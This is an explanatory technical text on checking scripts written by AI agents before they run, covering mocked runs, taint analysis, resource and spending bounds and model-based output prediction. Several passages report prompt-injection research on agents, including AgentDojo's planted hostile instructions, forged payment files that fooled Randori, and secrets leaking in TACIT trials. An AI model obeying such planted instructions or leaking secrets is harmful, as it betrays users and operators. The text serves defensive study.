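| Answer lost | Paid for the $20 invoice | Paid for the $50 invoice | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | Posted |
| 1, first page | 0 | 0 | None, script stops |
| 2, first refund | 40 | 50 | Posted, says $20 and $50 |
| 3, second refund | 20 | 100 | Posted, says $20 and $50 |
| 4, second page | 20 | 50 | None, script stops |
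| 5, chat message | 20 | 50 | Posted, but script ends in an error |

The third and fourth rows show the double refund, which is not apparent from the chat message. In the last row, the job is complete but the agent receives an error, so it may well run the script again. If the service keeps refunded invoices on the list, the second run refunds everyone again. A reviewer can test this by running the script twice without resetting the mock.

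This takes six runs. For a full page of 100 small disputes, the script makes 103 calls, so losing each answer in turn takes 104 runs, while a symbolic search has 4^100 paths. There are far fewer runs than paths because each run loses at most one answer, so none of the six runs covers the path where the answers to both requests for an invoice are lost.

The line `paid[id] = paid.get(id, 0) + amount` assumes that the service pays a repeated request again. The reviewer should also run the script against a version of the mock that refuses repeats. The script then stops the first time the response to a refund request is lost. The script needs a change whether the service pays repeated requests or refuses them.

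The agent that wrote the script will often write the mock too, and if it didn't think of lost answers when writing the script, it is unlikely to include them in the mock. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined changes from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Agents added mocks in 36 percent of their changes to tests, compared with 26 percent for everyone else. Judging by the names in the code, agents also used a narrower range of mocks, while other developers more often wrote fakes, which are simplified working versions of a service. Finding the double refund takes a fake, because the mock has to keep a record of what it has paid.

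### When the real run differs

After a clean mocked run, the reviewer approves the script and it runs for real. The real run can take a different path from the mocked one.

The data may have changed since the mocked run. If 41 new disputes of 50 dollars each arrive during the review, the real run pays them too and exceeds the manager's 2,000-dollar spending cap, although the approved log showed 70 dollars.

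The date may have changed between the mocked run and the real one. A script that deletes logs more than 30 days old removes three extra days of logs if someone tests it on Friday and approves it on Monday.

The script may also make random choices, sometimes without the word "random" appearing in its code. By default, Python varies the iteration order of a set of strings between runs, so a script that collects customers in a set and refunds the first ten may refund a different ten each time.

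Code can also behave differently under test, whether by accident or by design.

A reviewer can remove some of these differences by fixing the clock and the random seed to the same values in both runs. The reviewer can also fetch the disputes again just before the real run and repeat the mocked run if the list has changed. A new dispute could still arrive between that check and the real run. The reviewer can keep it from affecting the refunds by splitting the job into a script that fetches the disputes and a second script that contains only the approved refunds. The split also reduces the number of paths.

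## Tracing where secrets and user data can go

The log of the mocked run shows two customers' e-mail addresses in the chat message, but it covers only the disputes chosen for that run. The effect set from abstract interpretation covers every run, but it lists the message text as "any string". To find out whether an address can reach the chat in any run, an analysis has to follow the address through the script. **Taint analysis** does this by tracking values derived from marked data and checking whether they reach a place they shouldn't.

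### Sources, sinks and labels

A **source** is a place where data protected by a rule enters the script, and a **sink** is a place where data leaves it. Each value carries a **label**, the set of marks inherited from its sources. A **sanitiser** is an operation that may remove a mark, because its result no longer contains the protected data.

The refund script needs two marks, assuming that somebody has written down the rules:

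```
mark   source                          may go to
T      the billing token               billing service only
E      an invoice's "email" field      billing service only
```

The token is the secret string that proves to the billing service that a request comes from the company. A value can have the label {}, {T}, {E} or {T, E}. When the script combines two values, the result's label contains the marks from both.

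Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976 that such labels should form a lattice, like the summaries in an abstract domain. Data may flow from one label to any label that contains all the same marks, so it can gain marks but not lose them. Each sink limits the marks it accepts. The chat accepts only data labeled {}, while the billing service accepts data labeled with any subset of {T, E}.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a lattice of the same shape with the marks "secret" and "untrusted". The secret mark restricts where data may go, and the untrusted mark restricts what data may influence, so that text from a stranger's e-mail can't determine who receives a payment.

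### The refund script, line by line

The analysis steps through the script and records marks instead of values:

```
line   value or request               marks
 1     billing module                 T
 5     request for a page             T      to billing, allowed
 5     each invoice's id and amount   none
 5     each invoice's email           E
12     refund request                 T      to billing, allowed
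13     addresses in refunded          E
13     amounts in refunded            none
18     lines                          E
19     text of the message            E      to chat, not allowed
```

Line 13 is in a loop, but each pass can only add labels, so the labels soon stop changing. The result covers every path, whatever the number of invoices, and the reviewer can follow the address from line 5 through lines 13 and 18 to the chat. A cruder analysis that kept a single label for each whole invoice would find the same leak, but it would also flag a message containing only amounts, because the amounts would carry the same label as the address.

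The token never appears in the 19 lines. The billing module attaches it to each request, so whether the token can escape depends on that module's code. If the module put the whole request into its error messages, a refused refund on line 12 could send the token to the agent's context along with the error.

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) analyse the code of an agent's tools before deployment. In their example, one tool fetches news with an access token and stores the token in a dictionary shared by all the tools. Another sends the whole dictionary to a service that synchronises the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the token to a service that doesn't need it.

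ACaM first labels every channel as public, internal or secret. Fixed rules assign the label, and a language model can raise it but not lower it, so a mistake by the model at this step can cause a false alarm but can't hide a secret that the rules found. In 43 real agents, ACaM found 123 paths that could run code or expose credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists, but this doesn't show how often an agent would take one.

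### Posting a count instead

The simplest repair is to drop line 18 and post a number:

```
19  chat.post("#refunds", f"{len(refunded)} refunds confirmed")
```

An analysis that gives the whole list one label would still raise an alarm, because the list contains addresses. Storing only the amount on line 13 avoids this, since the script then never touches the addresses.

Changing the addresses wouldn't change the count, so the count reveals nothing about them. But it does depend on the amounts and on which refunds the service confirmed. If a colleague knows that only one customer has an open dispute, "1 refunds confirmed" reveals that this customer got the money back.

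Such a leak can carry only so much information. For one page of 100 disputes, the count has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log2(101), or about 6.7 bits. Garby and colleagues use the same calculation for a value chosen from n options. But the limit applies to each message, so a script that posted a running count after every invoice would reveal which invoices it had refunded, at up to one bit each.

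If the manager also marked the amounts as confidential, the count would inherit that mark, and someone would have to decide to remove it, which security researchers call **declassification**. Labelling a function as a sanitiser means making that decision in advance, so a careless label can cause the analysis to miss a leak. For example, an agent might replace each address with a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. If hashing is labelled as a sanitiser, the analysis will treat the hashes as safe to share, even though anyone with a list of customer addresses can compute the same hashes and match them.

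### Flows through branches

The leak on lines 13 to 19 is an **explicit flow**, in which the script copies marked data or computes a new value from it. Data can also leak through a branch:

```
found = False
if inv["email"] == "ann@example.com": found = True
```

No part of the address ends up in `found`, but anyone who learns the value of `found` learns whether the invoice is Ann's. This is an **implicit flow**, in which marked data decides which statements run.

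**Noninterference** rules out both. A script satisfies it if any two runs whose inputs differ only in marked data send identical data to every sink that isn't allowed to receive the marked data. A script that posts `found` violates it, since Ann's invoice and Bob's produce different messages. The repaired refund script satisfies it for e-mail addresses if every invoice has an address and the billing service's answers don't depend on the addresses.

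To catch implicit flows, an analysis also keeps a program-counter label, which holds the marks of every condition that decided whether the current line runs. An assignment inside the branch adds those marks to the variable, so `found` receives E. A static analysis keeps the mark on `found` after the branch whichever way the test goes, because a value of False also reveals information.

This method is sound, but it can reject harmless scripts because it tracks labels and not values. Suppose the agent chooses German or English wording based on the ending of the customer's address, and adds 1 to a refund counter in both branches. The counter ends up the same either way. But both additions depend on a test of the address, so the counter gets the label E and the analysis rejects it. Moving the addition out of the branch fixes that case. In longer scripts, a single early test can put a label on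 most of what follows, so some tools ignore implicit flows. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels while an agent runs, deliberately leaves out control flow that depends on secrets.

Whether a script finishes can also reveal something about the marked data. If an invoice has no e-mail field, line 13 stops the script and the chat receives nothing. Most proofs of noninterference allow this leak, which is small for a single run but can add up over many.

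### Before, during or after the run

Static taint analysis needs only the script's text, but some rules depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. For example, a company might allow a customer's address to go only to employees who already handle the case. If a script posts the address to a chat channel, the analysis can't tell who is in the channel, so it has to assume that someone there isn't allowed to see the address.

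A tracker that works during the run can use the exact values and look up the channel's members, but it covers only the path that the run takes. With Bob's invoice, the assignment `found = True` never runs. A tracker that marks variables only when the script assigns them therefore leaves `found` unmarked and lets the value `False` through to the chat.

Like any gate that checks one call at a time, a tracker also blocks late. It would stop the chat message on line 19 only after the script had sent every refund. The agent would then get an error and might run the script again, which risks sending second refunds, just as when the reply to the chat message gets lost. A static check rejects the script before it sends any refunds.

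*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines logs after the run. It looks for source data that reappears, reworded, at a sink. If it finds none, it replaces the suspect text with neutral content and tests whether the agent would still have taken the action. This resembles a test of noninterference on one pair of runs. NeuroTaint also stores labels with data that an agent saves and reads back days later, whereas an analysis of a single script loses track of an address once the script writes it to a file.

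In a test on 400 scenarios built by its own researchers, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of the real flows, and 92.1 percent of its warnings were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. An audit like this can improve the rules for later runs, but it can't take back addresses already posted in a chat.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks labels while a program written by a language model runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. A planner model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A separate model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts structured values, such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. As in Meijer's scheme, hostile text can't add a step because the plan is already written,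 though it can still change the value of a variable.

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to see it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy written as a Python function, which receives the arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call. One policy permits a password change only if the new password came from the user.

The refund script would need a rewrite before CaMeL could run it, because its restricted Python excludes open-ended `while` loops such as the one on line 4. A policy could then compare the readers of the message on line 19 with the members of the channel and deny the call.

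The policies block some useful work too. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. With two different models and no attacks, it completed this many of 48 attempts (16 tasks, three times each):

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |
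| Randori, policies on | 36 | 31 |

With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. With the policies off, five attacks succeeded in 622 runs, so most of the protection comes from writing the plan before reading any untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the plan would never contain.

### A formal account: LLMbda

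Randori, the third system in the table, is an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, their small language for agent programs. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that researchers use to reason about programs. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the language model. Once a program puts a secret in a prompt, later answers in that conversation are labeled secret too. A program can do sensitive work in a separate copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

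The main theorem establishes a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model generates during the run. Because a model's answers are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. It doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. By contrast, they found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some implicit flows, because it marks a variable only on the branch that the run takes.

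Agents often have to act on untrusted data, such as a bill they need to pay. LLMbda's explicit `endorse` operation marks an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that `endorse` can't be used to leak secrets. Without it, the number of completed attempts in Randori's results fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one that arrives in the same file. The comparison with CaMeL needs caution because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies are within the margin of error.

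### Checking the plan: CaMeLoT

CaMeLoT extends CaMeL with a check that runs before any tool does. The check turns the plan into a finite set of states, one for each step, and records which tool each step calls and whether the tool's arguments derive from untrusted data. A value derived from several others takes the least trusted label among them. The check ignores the plan's conditions, so it considers both branches of every `if` and any number of passes through a loop.

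A rule is a formula in temporal logic, which describes what must hold over the course of a run:

```
AG(call_send_direct_msg -> recipient_trusted)
```

AG means "at every step of every path", so the formula requires a trusted recipient whenever the plan sends a direct message. A model checker, a program that searches all the states, either confirms that the plan follows the rule or returns a path that breaks it. The planner model then uses that path to repair the plan.

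Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies before the run. The others depend on facts such as who can currently open a shared file. In a test of CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 AgentDojo tasks, 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user wanted. The systems gave the same verdict on 59 of the remaining 75. CaMeLoT alone accepted nine plans, and the researchers attribute most disagreements to CaMeL blocking on facts known only during the run. CaMeL alone accepted seven, probably in part because CaMeLoT treats every value of uncertain origin as untrusted. Such a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt at the plan, before any tool has run.

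Temporal logic can also express rules about order, such as requiring an approval before any refund. The researchers wrote seven faulty plans for a security team's agent, including one that opened an incident ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that go beyond CaMeL's checks on single calls.

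CaMeLoT leaves it to CaMeL to decide who may read a value, so it doesn't directly cover the rule about e-mail addresses. But a fixed rule that no address may ever reach the chat doesn't depend on a list of readers, and CaMeLoT's labels are configurable, so it should be possible to add one for addresses.

### Labels in the types: TACIT

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the compiler to track where sensitive data can go. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes scripts in Scala 3, whose types can record which capabilities a function holds, such as access to a file or the network. TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper called `Classified`. A script can apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities, and the result is also wrapped.

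If the refund script were written in Scala and the billing tool wrapped each address, a function that lowercased an address would compile, but one that posted it to the chat would not. The script could still post the number of addresses, because the length of a list of wrapped addresses is an ordinary number. Testing whether an address is Ann's would produce a wrapped True or False. An `if` outside the wrapper can't read that result, so this implicit flow is blocked without a program-counter label. Printing a wrapped value shows its contents to the user, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

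Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a project with a folder of secrets and ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 trials, they planted hostile instructions in material for an ordinary task, and in the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, secrets leaked in two trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 11 with MiniMax M2.5. With the wrapper on, Claude still completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0 percent.

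Writing Scala instead of ordinary tool calls did little harm to the models' performance. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer-service tasks, while one model's score on a set of software repairs fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent.

The guarantee depends on the compiler, the TACIT library and the system that runs the compiled code. It doesn't cover leaks through timing, and once a script starts an external command, only a list of permitted commands limits what happens. Python, in which agents write many of their scripts, has no comparable check. Even if a Python class imitated the wrapper, any script could read the contents of its objects.

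### When the data passes through a language model

Suppose the manager also wants to know why customers are complaining, and each invoice has a `complaint` field. The agent adds:

```
texts = [inv["complaint"] for inv in invoices]
summary = ask_model(f"Summarise these complaints: {texts}")
chat.post("#refunds", summary)
```

Customers often put their addresses in complaints, so `texts` should carry E. We can't tell from the code whether `summary` should carry it too, because that depends on what the model does with the prompt.

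Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, classify what can happen to a value at such a call. They collected 8,119 pairs of a value in a prompt and the resulting answer, using prompts from real Python programs. Their classification, PRISM, has 25 labels, organised by how much of the value survives and by whether the answer is prose, structured data or code. For a complaint, the five levels of survival might look like this:

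| What survives | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The exact words | Quotes the complaint, address included |
| The meaning | Retells the complaint in other words |
| The main points | "Most complaints concern late delivery" |
| A signal | "Angry", or a score of 4 |
| Nothing | The model ignores or refuses the text |

Three language models label each value by comparing it with the answer, and PRISM keeps a label if two of them agree. It treats a value as blocked only if all of the value's labels belong to the last level, for example because the model refused. This was true of 7 percent of the pairs.

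The researchers tested PRISM on 353 combinations of a value and a dangerous sink, such as a database query or a shell command. Human reviewers judged that the value could reach the sink in 110 of them. An analysis that assumes every value passes through the model finds all 110, but 69 percent of its warnings are false. With its best-performing model, PRISM found 93.6 percent of these 110 flows, and 27.5 percent of its warnings were false. Since PRISM's labels block so few values, much of the improvement probably comes from its other step, in which a language model reads the code between the answer and the sink.

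PRISM is sound only if the labels are right, and the labels come from answers the model has already given. A model that ignored an address in those answers may repeat it in a later one. The confirmed flows in the test ended at sinks such as database queries, shell commands and web requests, so the results may not apply to a summary posted to a chat.

For a script that is about to run once, it is safer to give the model's answer every mark in the prompt, as LLMbda and TACIT do. The summary then carries E, and the check rejects the message. The agent could instead have the script ask the model to choose one of eight fixed reasons for each complaint, discard any other answer, and post the totals. Each choice reveals at most three bits, and no address can appear in the message. The manager would still have to approve removing the mark.

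## Bounding compute, time and spending

Posting a count keeps the customers' addresses out of the chat, but the repaired script can still send any number of refund requests. Interval analysis found no upper limit on the total, which is correct but doesn't help a manager who expects a few dozen disputes. A **resource bound** is an upper limit on the time, memory, calls or money a script can use, as a function of its inputs. The manager can then calculate the limit from the number of pages of disputes.

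### A formula for the refund script

To derive a bound, an analysis first assigns each operation the amount of the resource it uses. If the resource is requests, lines 5, 12 and 19 use 1 each and all other lines use 0.

It then limits the number of passes through each loop. Albert, Arenas and colleagues, in *Automatic Inference of Upper Bounds for Recurrence Relations in Cost Analysis*, do this with a **ranking function**. This is a whole number computed from the loop's variables that is above zero whenever the loop goes round again and falls by at least 1 on each pass. The loop therefore can't make more passes than the number's starting value. The refund script has three loops:

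```
line   loop       ranking function              most passes
10     attempts   2 - attempt                   2
 8     invoices   invoices left on this page    100
 4     pages      P - page + 1                  P
```

P is the number of pages the script fetches, including the empty page that ends the loop. The limit of 100 assumes that the billing service respects the `per_page=100` on line 5.

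The analysis adds up the costs from the innermost loop outwards. An invoice takes at most 2 refund requests, so a page takes at most 200, plus 1 to fetch it. For the page loop, the analysis writes a **recurrence**, an equation that defines a cost in terms of the cost of a smaller case. Let C(k) be the most requests the loop can send with k pages left to fetch:

```
C(0) = 0
C(k) = 1 + 200 + C(k - 1)
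```

Solving the recurrence means finding a formula for C that doesn't refer to C itself. Each page adds 201 requests, so C(P) = 201P. The chat message adds one more, so the script sends at most 201P + 1 requests.

For P = 10, the bound is 2,011 requests. Ten pages hold at most 1,000 invoices of at most 50 dollars each, so the refunds should total at most 50,000 dollars. If the service pays every refund twice because the first response gets lost, customers receive 100,000 dollars.

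The bound on requests is slightly too high because the formula treats every page as full, although the last one is always empty. The true maximum for ten pages is 1,811. Albert and colleagues give a similar example, a loop whose three passes use 73, 72 and 48 units, followed by a final step that uses 2. The total is 195 (the paper prints 193, which leaves out the final step). Their method multiplies the largest pass by the number of passes, adds the final step and gets 221.

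### The script alone has no bound

The billing service determines P, so no ranking function for the page loop can use only the script's own variables. An analysis can therefore either give a cost formula that contains P or report that the cost is unlimited.

Changing line 4 to `while page <= 10:` limits P to 10. All ten pages can now be full, so the script could actually send 2,011 requests. It would also leave any disputes after the first 1,000 unpaid.

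A cap on pages does little to enforce the manager's 2,000-dollar spending cap, because a single page can lead to 10,000 dollars in payments. A cap on the running total works better. If the script stops whenever the next request would take `total` above 1,000 dollars, and line 9 excludes negative amounts, then it requests at most 1,000 dollars, including retries, whatever P is. But this guard doesn't limit the number of page requests, because pages with only large invoices add nothing to the total. With both caps, the script sends at most 2,011 requests and refunds at most 1,000 dollars.

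### How analysers bound loops

Albert and colleagues' solver is part of COSTA, a system for analysing Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. *COSTA* (Albert, Arenas and colleagues, 2008) describes a choice of resources to count, including instructions, memory and calls to a particular method. For the refund script, that method would be `billing.refund`.

COSTA replaces each data structure with its size, so a list of invoices becomes its length. Without the amounts, the analysis can't determine which invoices pass the test on line 9, so the equations for skipping and refunding an invoice both apply to every invoice. Albert and colleagues found that mathematics software such as Mathematica mostly can't handle such overlapping equations, so they wrote a solver that can. It solved a system of 346 equations, with at least 19 nested loops, in under a second on a 2008-era computer.

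The solver also handles recursion, where a procedure calls itself. Merge sort, for example, splits a list in half and calls itself to sort each half. For ten items, multiplying the steps in the longest call by the largest possible number of calls gives a bound of 10,230 steps. The solver can instead add up the steps at each level of splitting, which gives a bound of 50.

To bound the number of times a loop runs, Microsoft's SPEED project adds a counter `i` that starts at 0 and rises by 1 on each pass (Gulwani, 2009). A standard analysis then looks for invariants, which are facts that hold every time the run reaches a given line, and removes from them every variable except `i` and the script's inputs. For the refund script's page loop, the invariant is `i = page`. But `page` isn't an input, so removing it leaves no limit on `i`. With the cap on line 4, the analysis also finds that `page <=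 10`, which gives `i <= 10`.

Counters also help when multiplying the bounds of nested loops gives far too high a total. Suppose a script groups 1,000 sorted invoices by customer, with an outer loop that starts each group and an inner loop that runs to the end of it. Multiplying gives a bound of a million passes through the inner loop. A counter that never resets shows there are at most 1,000, because both loops move forward through the same list. For more complicated data, such as a list of lists, a user has to define measures of size, such as the total number of items.

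**Amortised analysis** spreads the work of an occasional large step over the small steps that led to it. Suppose the script collects one line per refund and sometimes posts all the collected lines as separate chat messages. A single pass could post hundreds of messages, so multiplying the maximum per pass by 1,000 passes could give a bound of a million. Amortised analysis instead gives each refund one credit when the script collects its line, and posting the message uses up that credit. The script therefore can't post more messages than it makes refunds.

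*Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) surveys tools that automatically infer bounds on a program's resource use. The tools attach an unknown number of credits to each element of a list, as part of the list's type, and collect the inequalities that the program's resource use imposes. A linear programming solver, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints, then finds numbers that satisfy them. Resource Aware ML, a functional programming language, uses this method. The method began with bounds proportional to the size of the input, and researchers have extended it to polynomial bounds, object-oriented programs and the fees that blockchain programs pay for each operation. The survey's list of extensions doesn't include one for Python.

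### Time, and cost analysis in industry

Designers of systems such as car brakes need to know a program's worst-case execution time, which depends on the processor as well as the code. Engineers therefore often combine analysis with measurement. Bünte, Zolda and colleagues, in *Improving the Confidence in Measurement-Based Timing Analysis*, explain that the hardest part is choosing the test inputs, because there is no practical way to judge how well a set of tests covers the worst case. Ermedahl, Fredriksson and colleagues (2009), in *Deriving the Worst-Case Execution Time Input Values*, combine static analysis with a systematic search for the input that takes longest. The resulting estimates are often much tighter than those that cover all inputs at once.

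An agent's script usually spends most of its time waiting for services, so a bound on its running time depends more on request timeouts than on the processor. If each request can take up to four minutes before it times out, 2,011 requests could take about five and a half days. If every request succeeds in half a second, ten full pages take about eight minutes. The estimate of five and a half days is sound, but a reviewer who rejected scripts because of it would reject nearly every script that uses a network.

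Infer, a code analyser from Meta, applies ideas from research on worst-case execution time to everyday software. According to its *Cost* documentation, Infer computes ranges for values, uses them to bound the number of passes through each loop, and solves the resulting constraints. For a loop that only traverses a list, it might return a bound of 8 × (length of the list) + 16. Developers use it mainly to compare versions of a program. If someone adds a call inside the loop that takes time proportional to its argument, Infer reports that the complexity has gone from linear to quadratic.

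Comparing versions could also help when an agent rewrites its script after a failure, since a new nested loop would show up. However, Infer doesn't support Python or recursion, and it returns "unknown" if the running time depends on a library call it has no model for. Without a model of the billing service, it would probably return "unknown" for the refund script too.

### Why money is harder than steps

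A script's bill is roughly the number of calls, times the amount each call uses, times the price. The code can at best give the number of calls, and even that can be misleading. If the `tools` module sends each refund request up to three times before it reports a timeout, line 12 can pay an invoice six times, and ten pages could cost 300,000 dollars. The code also doesn't show quotas. If the billing service accepts only 500 requests an hour and returns an error for the rest, the script stops partway with no chat message.

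The amount of data a script reads can matter more than the number of calls it makes. BigQuery, Google's service for querying large tables, can charge by the number of bytes a query reads. Suppose a script looks up each of 1,000 customers with a separate query, and each query reads a whole table of 2 tebibytes (about 2 trillion bytes). At an assumed price of 5 dollars per tebibyte, the script costs 10,000 dollars, and the table's size doesn't appear in the script. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, adding `LIMIT 10` to each query doesn't reduce the bill unless the table is clustered, which means that BigQuery stores it sorted by chosen columns.

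The provider knows the size of the table, so it can estimate the cost of a query better than any analysis of the script can. A BigQuery dry run checks a query without running it and returns the number of bytes the query would read, "assuming the tables are not modified". The dry run needs the complete text of the query, so if the script builds a query from the result of an earlier one, a reviewer can only dry-run an example of the later query.

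A setting called maximum bytes billed avoids this problem. BigQuery estimates each query just before running it and refuses, at no charge, any query whose estimate is over the limit. For clustered tables, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may refuse a query that would have stayed under the limit. The limit applies to each query separately, so a thousand queries with a limit of 10 gibibytes each can still read up to 10,000 gibibytes. To bound the total, the reviewer has to multiply the limit by a static bound on the number of queries.

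Google Cloud also offers daily quotas, which block further queries once a user or a whole project has read a set amount of data. If a script uses up the project's quota, colleagues can't run their queries either. Billing budgets only send e-mail alerts, and a short script may well finish before anyone reads one. Under Google's other pricing model, companies pay for reserved computing capacity instead of bytes read.

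### Searching for the costliest run

A static bound may be far above anything the script can reach. A symbolic search can check this by looking for the input that makes the script use the most resources. *WISE*, by Burnim, Juvekar and Sen, presents an early tool of this kind. Trying every path worked only for tiny inputs. For a standard shortest-route algorithm for networks, the search took a few minutes for inputs of size 4 and hadn't finished after 24 hours for size 5.

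WISE therefore tries every path only for small inputs and looks for a rule that the longest paths share. In a program that inserts numbers into a sorted list, the longest path always moves past the current element when it can. WISE then follows this rule for larger inputs, which leaves a single path. For a list of four numbers, that path produces the input 1, 2, 3, 4.

WISE counts branches, but the same idea would work for the refund script if the search counted refund requests instead. With up to three invoices, the script has 84 paths. In the paths with the most refund requests, every amount is at most 50 dollars and every first request times out. A full page that follows this pattern produces 200 refund requests, which equals the static bound, so the bound for a page can't be any lower.

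Burnim and colleagues prove that the method will find a reliable rule for any program if it searches inputs up to a large enough size, but their proof doesn't give that size. In their experiments, it was always below 10. A script that treats batches of more than 100 invoices differently would need a much larger size, and the search might not finish.

The cost of a refund also depends on the invoice, so a search for the most expensive run must cover amounts as well as paths. *Badger* (2018) describes a tool that treats such costs as unknowns and looks for the values that maximise them. For one page of the refund script, the tool would have to maximise the sum of 100 amounts of at most 50 dollars each, which gives 5,000 dollars before retries.

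*Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned rule with a language model. The model receives the path conditions for the worst-case runs on several small inputs and writes the condition for a larger one. The solver Z3 checks whether the model's condition is equivalent to the correct one. On 671 problems from 20 Java programs, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time. A small model with 3 billion parameters was right 10 percent of the time, and 41 percent after training with feedback from the solver.

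This check needs the correct condition, which comes from the exhaustive search that the method is supposed to replace, so the problems are limited to size 30. For larger inputs, a reviewer could find an input that satisfies the model's condition and run the program on it in isolation. This would show that the program can use at least that many resources, but a worse input might still exist.

### Predicting the agent's own bill

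The agent that writes the script also costs money, and its cost is harder to bound because it depends on what the model does next. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to estimate how many tokens they would need for each of 500 software repairs. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. The most expensive of four runs on the same task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. Estimating also used tokens, about a third as many as the repair itself for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than twice as many for two older Claude models.

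Two later papers are more optimistic. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a cost spread of only 1.34 times between runs with identical task descriptions, and finds that the distribution of costs takes little compute to predict. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that updates its forecast of the remaining cost as the agent works, without asking a language model for the estimate. All three papers measure the agent's token use, so their error rates don't apply to cloud bills for the scripts it writes.

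What a script prints links the two kinds of cost. Bai and colleagues found that most of an agent's cost comes from rereading its growing context at every step. If a script prints 1,000 lines of about 10 tokens each and the agent then takes 20 more steps, the agent reads about 200,000 extra tokens, although providers charge less for text they have recently processed. A static bound on printed output would therefore also help limit the agent's bill.

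### Refusing before the run or stopping during it

With a cap of ten pages and no cap on the total, the upper bound on the refund script's spending is 100,000 dollars. A reviewer who compares this with the 2,000-dollar spending cap will reject the script every time, even on a day with three disputes. If the billing module blocked requests once the script had asked for 2,000 dollars, the script could run on days with few disputes.

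On a busy day, the hard limit would stop the script after 40 refunds of 50 dollars. If the block raises an uncaught error, the run ends without a chat message, and someone has to check the billing records to see who received money before it is safe to run the script again. A time limit can be worse, because it may kill the script after the service has received a refund request but before the response arrives.

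The script can handle a limit more gracefully if it checks `total` itself, exits its loops when the next request would exceed the cap, and posts a message about the refunds it has made. The remaining invoices would still need another run.

A better option is to calculate the bound after the data is available but before any money moves. If one script fetches the disputes and a second contains the n approved refunds, the second sends at most 2n + 1 requests and pays at most twice the sum of the refunds. For 30 disputes totaling 900 dollars, the bound is 61 requests and 1,800 dollars, so the reviewer can approve the script. For 25 disputes of 50 dollars each, the bound is 2,500 dollars, and the reviewer would reject the script, although it would pay only 1,250 dollars if every request got a response. Removing the retry halves the bound and makes the script acceptable. A hard limit in the billing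 module is still useful, because the bound would be wrong if the module retried requests on its own.

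## Asking a language model to predict the run

A reviewer can also give the refund script to a language model and ask what it will do. The script doesn't run, unlike in a mocked run, where a model answers its requests. The model would probably reply that the script refunds every disputed invoice of 50 dollars or less and notifies the team. That describes most runs correctly, but it leaves out the customers' addresses and the double refund.

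More specific questions are easier to grade. Researchers have asked models to predict a program's output, to trace it step by step, to judge whether an execution path is possible, and to simulate the whole environment.

### Predicting the output or the final state

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, built 400 test cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. The models received the program and its input, but could not run code or use other tools. One program loops over a text of zeros and ones. The models had to predict what it prints for a text of 5 characters and for one of 1,002. For the longer text, they also had to give the values of three variables halfway through the loop and after it.

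The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with missing answers counted as wrong:

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8 27B | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, shorter run | 93.0 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 46.2 |
| Output, longer run | 77.0 | 71.0 | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| Variables inside the loop | 65.5 | 52.8 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5 | 39.8 | 14.5 | 11.8 |

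The longer inputs also change which branches the program takes and how large its numbers get, so length alone may not explain the drop. The hardest cases came from one routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other six model settings answered none.

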